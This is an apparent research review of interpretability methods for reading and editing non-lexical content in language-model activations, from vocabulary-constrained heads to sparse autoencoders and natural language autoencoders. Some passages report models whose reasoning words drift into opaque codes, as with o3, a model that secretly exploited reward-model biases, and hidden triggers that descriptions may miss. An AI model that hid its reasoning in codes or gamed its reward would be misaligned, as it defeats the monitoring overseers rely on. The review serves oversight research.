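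Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) found in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* that early in training, the predictions of translation models closely matched token frequencies, whatever the context. Chang and Bergen had seen the same in language models after about 1,000 updates. But those models later used the context, and the tied head didn't. Ordinary heads can also take the shortcut, because everything a head writes to the residual stream can reach the logits. So the shortcut may explain how the tied head's output became constant, but not why it stayed constant.

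The sigmoid might explain that. Suppose the head gave every token a weight between 0 and 1 and wrote the weighted sum of their embeddings. If the inputs to the sigmoid start near zero, all 50,257 weights start near 0.5, and the head begins by writing about half the sum of all the embeddings at every position. For the head to promote only a few tokens, training has to push nearly all the weights towards 0, where the sigmoid is almost flat and learning is slow. Oskin doesn't say whether the tie worked this way, but any sigmoid after $W_O$ could saturate.

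### Would non-lexical content produce a constant?

A head that writes a constant has lost its lexical content as well as its non-lexical content, which looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what tokens can express. If non-lexical content were the obstacle, we would expect the head to lose only that part and still respond to the text, though the model's loss would rise. Ait Hou and Hwa found that an attention head's output at a position depends partly on the word there, so the head should have had some lexical content to keep.

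Units also collapse when their writes are not constrained to the vocabulary, and in those cases the vocabulary cannot be the cause. In Oskin's bounded heads, 27–58% of the value channels counted as constant, depending on the design and the penalties. In the models that combined bounded attention with set-operation feed-forward layers, the figure was 64–69%. In Oskin's model with unconstrained writes, the crispness penalty left only 2% of feed-forward operands selective.

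An output bias would test the shortcut directly. Meister and colleagues add a bias $b$ to the final logits and set it to the log token frequencies before training starts. The prediction then splits into two factors:

$$p(t \mid \text{context}) \;\propto\; e^{z_t(\text{context})}\, e^{b_t}, \qquad b_t = \log f_t$$

A head that still wrote the log frequencies would count them twice. In the three-token example, the probabilities would become 78%, 20% and 2%, and the loss would rise from 0.90 to 1.02.

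Adding a bias and letting the model learn it isn't enough. Meister and colleagues found that a bias that started at zero hardly changed during training, so the models must have encoded frequency elsewhere. When the bias started at the log frequencies, the rest of the network seemed to specialise in other things. With the bias removed, an ordinary model still gave common tokens higher probabilities, but the model that started with log frequencies showed the opposite trend. Its translation quality was as good or better on five of six datasets. Meister and colleagues tested only translation models, but the calculation applies to any model trained with cross-entropy.

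Three changes to the tied head would help separate the possible causes:

| Change | What a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fix an output bias at the log token frequencies | The frequency shortcut caused the collapse |
| Remove the sigmoid after $W_O$ | Saturation caused it |
| Replace the token embeddings with random directions | Something about the token directions caused it |

Evidence for Oskin's argument would instead be that, with the bias in place and the sigmoid removed, the head responds to the text but predicts less well than a free head, and that the gap shrinks as the designer lets the head combine more tokens. With no limit on the number or size of the coefficients, there should be no gap, because token directions that span the activation space can express anything the head writes.

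The cited work doesn't supply this evidence either, since the toy model predicts superposition for sparse features, and some of Sun and colleagues' dense latents are closely tied to the vocabulary. Still, the function vectors suggest that some of what heads move probably has no short description in tokens, and a head limited to a few tokens would lose it. The collapsed head doesn't show how much that would matter.

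### Pressing every layer towards the answer

A month later, in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin reported a related experiment with full results. During training, a penalty compared the logit lens's prediction at each of the 12 layers, $p_\ell$, with the model's final prediction $p$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{12} \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\ell)$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two predictions agree, so the penalty trains every layer's prediction to match the final one. Without the penalty, the angle between the middle layers' logits and the final logits was 75 degrees. With it, the angle fell from 45 degrees to 15 as Oskin raised the penalty's strength $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10. Accuracy on LAMBADA was 27% without the penalty and 14% with the strongest one, while perplexity on held-out text rose from 19 to 28.

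Penalizing only the angle hurt the scores much less. Six of fifteen runs produced usable models, which averaged 25.8% on LAMBADA and a perplexity of 19.5. Ordinary training produced five usable models in nine runs, averaging 26.6% and 19.2. But the angle penalty also caused two unusual internal changes that the benchmark scores didn't reflect. In total, the feed-forward layers raised the answer's logit by 9,103 on average, and attention lowered it by 8,113. In ordinary models, the feed-forward layers raised it by only 255. The effective number of dimensions in the first half of the network also fell from about 25 to 14.

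Oskin's explanation is based on attention, not superposition. Attention averages values from several positions. If each value contained a prediction of its own next word, the average would mix these predictions, and a head attending equally to two positions might promote "of" and "times" where neither belongs. To test this, Oskin rotated the values of trained models by 10 degrees towards the final logits. The loss rose 64 times as much as after a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated value, without averaging, the ratio was only 1.05.

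This is good evidence that trained models keep attention's content away from the prediction, but not that they keep it away from words. Oskin measures angles to the final logits at one position. In "The bank raised its", a head might copy "bank" to the last position so that a later layer can predict "rates". The copied content is entirely lexical, but the penalty would discourage it because "bank" isn't the next word. The rotation test also changes models that are already trained. A model trained with rotated values from the start could have learned to work with them.

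Other work also separates the prediction from the rest of the activation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) proposes that models must keep prediction-related structure separate from the much larger variation around it. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) builds the separation into the architecture with two streams. Layers can write and erase freely in the first stream but can only add to the second, which is the only input to the unembedding. A designer could require only the second stream to keep its content in the vocabulary.

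### Backpack models

Some language models already come close to this arrangement. In a Backpack model, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, every vocabulary word has 16 learned "sense vectors" that don't depend on the context. The model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{k=1}^{16} \alpha_{kij}\, C_k(x_j), \qquad \text{logits}_i = W_U\, o_i$$

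Here $C_k(x_j)$ is the vector for sense $k$ of the word at position $j$. An ordinary transformer computes the nonnegative weights $\alpha$ from the text. Each part of the prediction therefore belongs to a particular word and sense. Multiplying a sense vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. These tokens are the same in every text, but how strongly the vector promotes them varies.

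With this constraint, Hewitt and colleagues' largest model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 Small, but needed about 170 million parameters to GPT-2 Small's 124 million. Oskin also cites Backpack models as matching GPT-2 while allowing predictable edits. In one such edit, Hewitt and colleagues reduced gender bias in the model's choice of pronouns by weakening one sense of nouns for professions.

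The words at the output keep their meanings because the loss compares the logits with the token that comes next. A model that swapped "cat" and "mortgage" in its output would predict badly. The loss doesn't fix the meanings of the senses in this way. Training determines what sense 10 of "nurse" will be, and people have to infer its meaning from the tokens it promotes. A sense vector also scores the whole vocabulary, so a few top tokens may describe it poorly.

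Backpack models are therefore a counterexample only to a broad version of Oskin's claim. They show that a language model can do well when it predicts only from a weighted sum of vectors belonging to words. But the transformer that computes the weights has an ordinary residual stream and attention values, and any non-lexical content can stay there. For example, the transformer could represent that the text is sarcastic and give different senses large weights as a result, without any sense vector representing sarcasm.

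### Search engines with words as coordinates

SPLADE, a method for search engines from 2021, uses words as coordinates more literally. It turns each query and document into a list of weights, one for every token in the vocabulary of BERT, and most of the weights are zero. *CASPER* (2025) gives the calculation. If $w_{ij}$ is the score that BERT's language-modelling layer gives token $j$ at position $i$ of a text, the token's weight and the match between document $d$ and query $q$ are

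$$w_j = \max_i \log\big(1 + \text{ReLU}(w_{ij})\big), \qquad s(q,d) = \sum_j w_j^d\, w_j^q$$

A document about heart attacks can get a positive weight for "cardiac" even if it never uses the word, so a search for "cardiac" can find it. According to *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* (2021), learned methods that add terms in this way retrieve documents more effectively. The drawback is longer lists to search, since queries in the second version of SPLADE contained about four times as many different terms as those of another method.

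These models evidently work well despite the vocabulary constraint, but they have to adapt to it. *Latent Terms* (2026) notes that competitive retrieval takes considerably more than applying the language-modelling layer to a text. SPLADE trains on examples of a query, a relevant document and an irrelevant one, and learns to give the relevant document the higher score. A penalty keeps the lists sparse.

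This training doesn't require a word to keep its meaning. If "cat" and "mortgage" swapped weights in every query and document, the scores would stay the same, because each one is a sum of products over the whole vocabulary. The penalty wouldn't change either. A model that uses the "cat" coordinate for mortgages therefore does exactly as well as one that uses it for cats. The ordinary meanings have an advantage only at the start of training, because SPLADE begins from a language model that has already learned them.

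The sparsity penalty can push a model to use tokens for content unrelated to their ordinary meanings. In its usual form, the penalty averages each token's weight over a batch of texts and sums the squares of these averages. Raising a token's average from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore adds 0.11 to the penalty, while raising an unused token's average from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. If a model needs to distinguish riverbanks from lenders, marking the difference with an unused token adds less to the penalty than putting more weight on "river", which is already in use.

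*The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* (2025) tested a larger vocabulary whose entries started from random weights. A model with this vocabulary retrieved better than ordinary SPLADE, though searches took more computation. Retrieval therefore doesn't depend on coordinates that begin as words. The paper conjectures that both kinds of entry gradually become a "ranking-centric latent vocab", in which an entry means whatever helps with ranking. The experiment doesn't establish this for the ordinary words, and because the random vocabulary was also larger, its size could explain its advantage. Pretraining the entries still helped limit the computation needed for searches.

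Some of the weights SPLADE learns are odd. *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* reports a query to which the model added "is" with a weight of 70, "the" with 56 and "for" with 46. Keyword search engines usually ignore such words because they appear almost everywhere. The model may use them as codes for something else. But "is" could also keep part of its meaning, since it often appears in definitions, which some queries ask for. The weights alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

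Coordinates can be useful without corresponding to words. *Latent Terms* argues that a keyword-like vocabulary is easy to extract from dense retrievers, which represent a text as an ordinary activation with no coordinate for any word. SPLADE may therefore succeed more because its coordinates are sparse and reusable than because they are attached to words.

### Describing images with words

SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this drift because it never trains its dictionary. It works on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space so that an image lies near text that describes it. The dictionary consists of CLIP's embeddings of about 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions. For an image embedding $z$, SpLiCE looks for a few non-negative weights $w$ that rebuild it:

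$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \|w\|_1$$

The columns of $C$ are the word embeddings, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer words. A photograph of a beach might become some "sand", some "ocean" and a little "holiday". (SpLiCE first subtracts the average image and the average text, because CLIP stores the two kinds of embedding in slightly different regions.)

Bhalla and colleagues found that classifiers still performed well when they used these short lists in place of the full embeddings. But CLIP is trained to match image embeddings to captions, so much of the embeddings' content should already be lexical. Attention values are not trained to match captions, so SpLiCE's success is little evidence about whether they could be written in the same way.

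With a fixed dictionary, "sand" always has the direction that CLIP gives the word. The sparse fit can still include a word that isn't true of the image, because it selects words to minimise distance. If no entry fits some part of the embedding, two or three loosely related words may approximate it better than any accurate one. A list of words also omits how things are related, so a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog could get the same description.

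### Reasoning in mixtures of tokens

A model that reasons in text picks one token at each step, and the embedding of that token is the next input. Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the alternatives open by feeding in a mixture:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_t p_t\, e_t$$

If the model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times that of "multiply". The method needs no further training. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on mathematics and programming problems by up to about 2.5 percentage points and shortened the reasoning by up to 22%. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models mostly follow the token with the largest weight in the mixture, so the method behaves much like always choosing the most probable token.

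In *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition*, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason in weighted mixtures of tokens. "Superposition" here refers to these mixtures, not to representing more features than there are dimensions. Earlier methods, such as Coconut (2024), feed the model's final activation back in directly, without constraining it to the vocabulary. The vocabulary mixtures did better than these unrestricted activations on several mathematics tests. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, they matched ordinary written reasoning with chains up to four times shorter.

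This is the clearest case in which a vocabulary constraint improved results. The weights are probabilities, so they can't be negative and must add up to 1. This rules out the large, cancelling coefficients that would let token directions express anything. The constraint probably helps because the model was trained with token embeddings as inputs, not raw final activations. But it applies only to what passes from one step to the next. Within a step, attention values and the residual stream are unconstrained, as in a Backpack model.

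### When a word becomes a code

A mixture that starts out readable may not stay readable. If training rewards only the final answer, the model can use "add" in any way that leads to right answers. The prompt uses the same embedding matrix, so the token's role in ordinary text still ties it to its usual meaning, but the reward does nothing to keep its role in the mixture the same as its role in text.

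Text can also consist of real tokens without showing what the model is doing. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its written reasoning in ways that didn't fit their usual meanings. In a more artificial case, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to solve problems after a row of dots instead of written steps. The dots gave the models extra positions to compute in, and the content was entirely in the activations.

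Codes can also bring superposition back. GPT-2's vocabulary contains about 1.26 billion pairs of tokens. A model can represent a concept that has no token by assigning it a pair such as "cat" and "Tuesday", just as the toy network with five neurons assigned ten features to its ten pairs of neurons. The "cat" coordinate then turns on for cats and for every concept whose pair includes "cat". This makes it polysemantic in the same way as a neuron, but its familiar name makes the polysemanticity harder to recognise.

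Replacing words with synonyms would be a simple test of whether a model uses them with their ordinary meanings. Suppose a reasoning step relies on "add", and a researcher moves that token's weight to "plus". If the model depends on the ordinary meaning of "add", the answer should usually stay the same. If "add" has become a code, the change should do about as much damage as moving the weight to an unrelated word of similar frequency. For SPLADE, the researcher could swap in synonyms in the queries but not in the documents, then measure how far the relevant documents fall in the ranking.

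### Constraining what a unit detects or what it writes

A word attached to a unit can describe the inputs that activate it or the effect it has, and constraining one doesn't fix the other. A unit that always writes the "bank" direction can still activate on text about fraud and text about cricket. The autoencoder entries in *VASAE* have this weakness, since the penalty pulls an entry's direction towards a token's embedding but doesn't determine which texts activate the entry. Conversely, a bounded unit that activates only on text about fraud can add any vector to the residual stream.

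Oskin's experiments don't fairly compare the two kinds of constraint. The head with the constrained write was tied to the vocabulary and had a sigmoid after $W_O$, while the successful heads were not tied and had a sigmoid before $W_O$. We therefore don't know whether a tied write could work without the sigmoid, or whether a sigmoid after $W_O$ would cause a collapse even without the tie.

Later results also weaken the case for bounding units as such. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin used a feed-forward unit's weights to predict which tokens would activate it most, then inserted tokens into real texts to see which ones did. The scores below are corrected for chance, so 0 is no better than guessing:

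| Activation function | Bounded? | Top 8 tokens | Top 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | No | 59% | −10% |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 78% | 82% |
| Softplus | No | 80% | 82% |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU with no upper limit, yet it did as well as the sigmoid. In both functions, a larger input always gives a larger output. GELU lacks this property for negative inputs, since it turns −0.75 into −0.17 but −3 into −0.004. A token that the weights oppose strongly can therefore leave a GELU unit with a higher output than a token they oppose weakly, so predictions from the weights put many tokens in the wrong order.

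This comparison covers only feed-forward units, because the sigmoid and softplus models both had bounded attention values. It doesn't show whether unbounded values could be equally readable. Bounding does have a drawback in attention, because a sigmoid with an input of zero outputs 0.5, so a channel that detects nothing still passes on 0.5 from every position. When Oskin set a channel to detect a chosen token, a conventional head gathered −0.06 without the token and 0.38 with it, while the bounded head gathered 0.485 and 0.524. Scaling the channel's weights to suit the sigmoid made the difference much larger. Without that adjustment, most of the bounded channel's output is constant, even though its write is unconstrained and not tied to the vocabulary.

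## What else can be used to read and edit non-lexical content?

Reading an activation through the vocabulary can fail because no token names the content or because the unembedding reads along the wrong directions. Some methods avoid both problems by taking their descriptions from a learned dictionary, from example texts or from a language model that writes sentences. They need different inputs and go wrong in different ways:

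| Method | Input | Output | Usual check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A few active latents, which people label afterwards | How well the latents rebuild the activation | Good reconstruction from the wrong directions |
| Difference of means | Texts with and without a property | One direction | Whether adding it has the expected effect | Including anything else that differs between the texts |
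| Nearest neighbours | One activation and a collection of texts | Words in context with similar activations | Whether the words fit | A neighbour even when nothing fits |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer | Questions with known answers | Confident guesses |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A short description | How well a second model can rebuild the activation from it | Invented details |

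### Learned dictionaries

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a simple form of sparse autoencoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction, which has length 1. The offsets $b$ and $c$ are learned. The last term of the loss is the sparsity penalty, which is lower when the strengths add up to less. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third latent alone can rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) at strength 1, and so can the first two together at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. Those two strengths add up to 1.4, so the penalty is lower for the third latent alone. Using the third latent is right if features are sparse, but if the first two features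 were active together, the autoencoder would represent them as a third feature that was absent.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without polysemantic neurons, and they give a small example of why this is hard. In it, four features are equally common, never occur together and each predict a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training a model to predict text therefore favors a polysemantic neuron even when there is no superposition. Training an autoencoder on squared error doesn't necessarily favor polysemantic units, which is one reason to use a separate dictionary.

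The sparsity penalty treats dense features differently from rare ones. Take an on-off feature with strength $s$ that is active on a share $p$ of tokens and overlaps with no other feature. Minimising the loss gives its latent a strength of

$$s - \frac{\lambda}{2(1-p)}$$

whenever the feature is active, or zero if this is negative. With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent's strength is 0.90 for a feature on one token in a thousand, 0.80 for a feature on half of all tokens, and zero for one on 90% of them. In the last case, the autoencoder does better to put the feature into the offset $b$ and use a latent in the opposite direction for the other 10% of tokens. "This text is in English" could then appear in the dictionary as a latent for text that isn't. A quantity that varies at every token, such as position in a sentence, can't become sparse in this way. The penalty discourages latents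 for it but doesn't prevent them, as the dense latents in Gemma show.

The penalty also favours specific features over general ones. Suppose every mention of Paris activates a "Paris" feature and a "place name" feature, which have perpendicular directions and strength 1. Two latents add 2 to the sum of strengths, but a single latent along the combined direction adds only 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore leave the "place name" latent off for Paris but turn it on for other places, which is called feature absorption. A large dictionary may also replace a general latent with many specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Abstract features are often the general ones, so these faults are a particular problem when looking for non-lexical content.

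### How good are the dictionaries?

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has learned the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, four leading autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth 43%, in all cases mainly the most frequent ones. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an autoencoder can miss most of them and still reconstruct the activations well.

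On Gemma 2 2B, their autoencoders with partly random weights scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. However, one version kept each latent's direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any chosen feature perpendicular to that point. Some of these "random" latents may therefore have learned a good deal. The scores still show that common tests can't distinguish a well-fitted dictionary from a much poorer one.

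Better tests are hard to design. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two standard measures could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer. On several others, which of four similar designs scored best depended on the random seed used in training. In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which uses artificial data with known features, one design improved its reconstruction by fitting the noise from superposition without learning the true features.

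Classifiers trained directly on activations are a simpler alternative to autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares them with classifiers built on an autoencoder's latents, and finds that using latents gives no overall improvement across more than 100 datasets. Both kinds of classifier need labelled examples of a property that the researcher already has in mind. An autoencoder's dictionary can suggest properties that nobody thought to label, which is a better reason to use an autoencoder. Researchers intend a latent's label to hold for every text, so they have to test it on varied text, as they do for neurons.

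### Directions from contrasting examples

If a researcher already knows which property to look for, a set of examples can replace the dictionary. The difference of means is the average activation in texts that have the property minus the average in similar texts that don't. If an activation is a sum of features, as in the linear picture, the result is

$$d = \sum_i \big(\bar{x}_i^{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_i^{\text{without}}\big)\, W_i$$

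where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ in each set and $W_i$ is its direction. Features that are equally strong in both sets cancel. The property doesn't need a token or even a short name, as long as people can collect examples of it. But everything else that differs between the sets stays in. If the texts about France mention food 30 percentage points more often than the others, $d$ includes 0.3 of the "food" direction.

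The result is a direction for writing the property, and the best direction for reading it may be different.

Oskin used this method to make the most legible model continue a text as if it had mentioned France. The target was the model's own next-token prediction after a genuine mention of France earlier in the text. Oskin then removed the mention, edited the activations and measured the divergence from that target, where zero is a perfect match:

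| Concept | No edit | Difference of means | Token embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.77 | 0.45 | 13–30 |
| Ocean | 0.60 | 0.31 | 13–30 |

The difference of means removed 42% of the divergence for "France" and 48% for "ocean". It promoted related words such as "Paris" and "French", while the embedding mostly promoted the concept's own name. Oskin says the better edit reproduces genuine presence, but more than half of the divergence remained.

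The contrast with the embedding is partly due to how Oskin applied it. Adding the embedding at zero strength would give the same divergence as no edit, 0.77, so a divergence of 13 or more means that the embedding was added far too strongly, whatever its direction. Oskin also describes adding it late, when few layers remain to respond to it. A fairer test would add both vectors at the same layer and tune the strength of each. Because both concepts are ordinary words, the result suggests that even lexical content has its own direction in the middle of a network, but it does not show that the content is non-lexical.

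### What makes an edit local?

A unit can be edited even if people can't name its output. For 294 feed-forward units in the same model, Oskin strengthened a token in each unit's output until the edits were equally effective, then measured the side effects, meaning how much predictions changed where the unit was inactive. Units that fired more crisply tended to have smaller side effects (rank correlation −0.56), and units that were active on more tokens tended to have larger ones (+0.43). Units whose outputs decoded to nameable tokens also tended to have larger side effects (+0.48), so a readable output did not indicate that a unit was safer to edit.

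Crispness has a large effect, but the effect is partly built into the measure, as in Oskin's comparison with GELU neurons. Units that were within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 on at least 90% of positions had side effects about 370 times smaller than units that were that close on fewer than 50% of positions. Depth may also contribute, because most of the units with large side effects were in the first layers. Correlations within single layers would show whether decodability has any effect of its own.

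Oskin also built a detector for a combination of concepts by setting the input weights of one unit's operand $A$ to the difference-of-means direction for "king" and those of operand $B$ to the direction for "France". The product $A \cdot B$ peaked at 0.35 in texts with both concepts and stayed at zero in the others. A conventional neuron can also do this with a suitable offset, although Oskin says it can't because it only adds its inputs. If each concept adds 1 and the offset is −1.5, a ReLU neuron outputs 0.5 for both together and 0 for either alone. The compound-word neurons in the Pythia models seem to work similarly. Set-operation units make such an edit more convenient because each concept has its own set of weights.

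### From tokens to phrases

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes methods that break an activation into parts from methods that describe it as a whole. A sentence can combine ordinary words to describe something no single token names, such as the task behind a function vector. Its grammar can also express relations and negation, which a list of tokens leaves out.

The simplest of these methods uses phrases from existing text. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored the activations of every token at eight layers. For a new activation, the method returns the tokens with the most similar stored activations, together with their captions. The captions clarify ambiguous tokens such as "stories", which means floors rather than tales in "building with many stories".

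LatentLens was tested on models that process patches of an image as if they were tokens. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the top five words for each patch fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models, at least one word fitted for 68% of patches with LatentLens, 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. Part of the gap may arise because LatentLens takes its words from image captions, and a random caption word is more likely to fit an image than a random entry from the whole vocabulary. Restricting the other two methods to words from the captions would be a useful control.

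The neighbours also describe only one activation. If the closest matches to an activation are all words that begin a clause, a person still has to notice the pattern and test whether it holds in other texts.

### Asking questions about activations

A language model can also write a new description. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, inserts an activation into a different prompt and lets the same model continue the text. It requires no training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models for this task and found that they did better. An activation oracle receives a question and a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the method adds the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

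$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This keeps the direction of $v$ but discards its length, so the oracle can't read anything that depends on length alone.

The training set contained about a million examples: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks where the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activations. The researchers tested whether an oracle could find information that was not in the text by using models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

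In a second test, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle saw activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For three open models, accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food was about 14%, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The oracles extracted some information, but most of their answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty and often answer even when they have little evidence.

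An oracle can also give a correct answer that the activation doesn't contain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. For instance, if it recognises a quotation, it can supply the next word from its own memory. The tuned lens can also output a word that the model hasn't yet computed, but an oracle can make much more complex inferences.

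### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. Both copies first train on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the descriptions could turn into gibberish that the second copy could still decode. In three Claude models, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

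These descriptions can express content that is hard to find in a list of tokens. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

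Editing the text description can also change the model's behaviour. In one example, Opus was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The steering succeeded about half the time. In another test, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalised" made the model give more odd numbers. This edit is harder to explain as promoting a particular word, because the description didn't contain the new answer.

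### How a good description can be false

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies it. Suppose a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty but mentions no king. A description that names one still helps the second model rebuild the activation, because it points to the right dynasty. Measurements by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this explanation of how invented details can help. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims harmed it more when they were related to the text.

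Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well the second model could tell true descriptions from false ones. It preferred the right description to one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it preferred the original only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same description with one false claim added. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this isn't clearly better than chance. Denamganaï treated the autoencoder's descriptions as true, although they often contain mistakes, so some comparisons may have been between two false descriptions. The test also covered only claims checkable against the conversation, not claims about the model's internal reasoning.

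People can reduce the risk in several ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a reward for claims that a language model could verify from the text. Using the reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague. Longer training without the reward kept improving reconstruction, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem.

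Bazzani and Mossing also give some of the best evidence that such descriptions can reveal non-lexical content. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. These properties affect the whole text and needn't appear in it as words. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B did better when it read descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text itself. However, the model that wrote the descriptions had received extra training, while the one that read the text had not. Training another copy to describe texts in the same way would show how much of the advantage comes from the activations.

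Extra knowledge in the describing model is also a concern in an auditing test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. AI agents audited a model that had secretly learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Agents with natural language autoencoders could discover this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, and they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the general idea behind them. However, the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the biases. Some of its descriptions may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations.

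The researchers also warn that a model may be unable to put some content into words. For instance, measuring the activations might reveal a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that never appears in a description.

### From one activation to a general meaning

Oracles and natural language autoencoders usually describe an activation on one input. This suits locally monosemantic units, whose meaning depends on the text, but monitoring new texts requires a description that applies to a fixed direction. Karvonen and colleagues designed their oracles to accept fixed directions as well, including those of sparse-autoencoder latents.

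Oskin's clause-boundary feature would be a good test because its direction is known and no token seems to name it. If an oracle described the direction as marking the start of a clause, researchers could label clause boundaries in new texts and measure how well the direction detects them. This would give them a general meaning for the feature and evidence for it that doesn't depend on the oracle.
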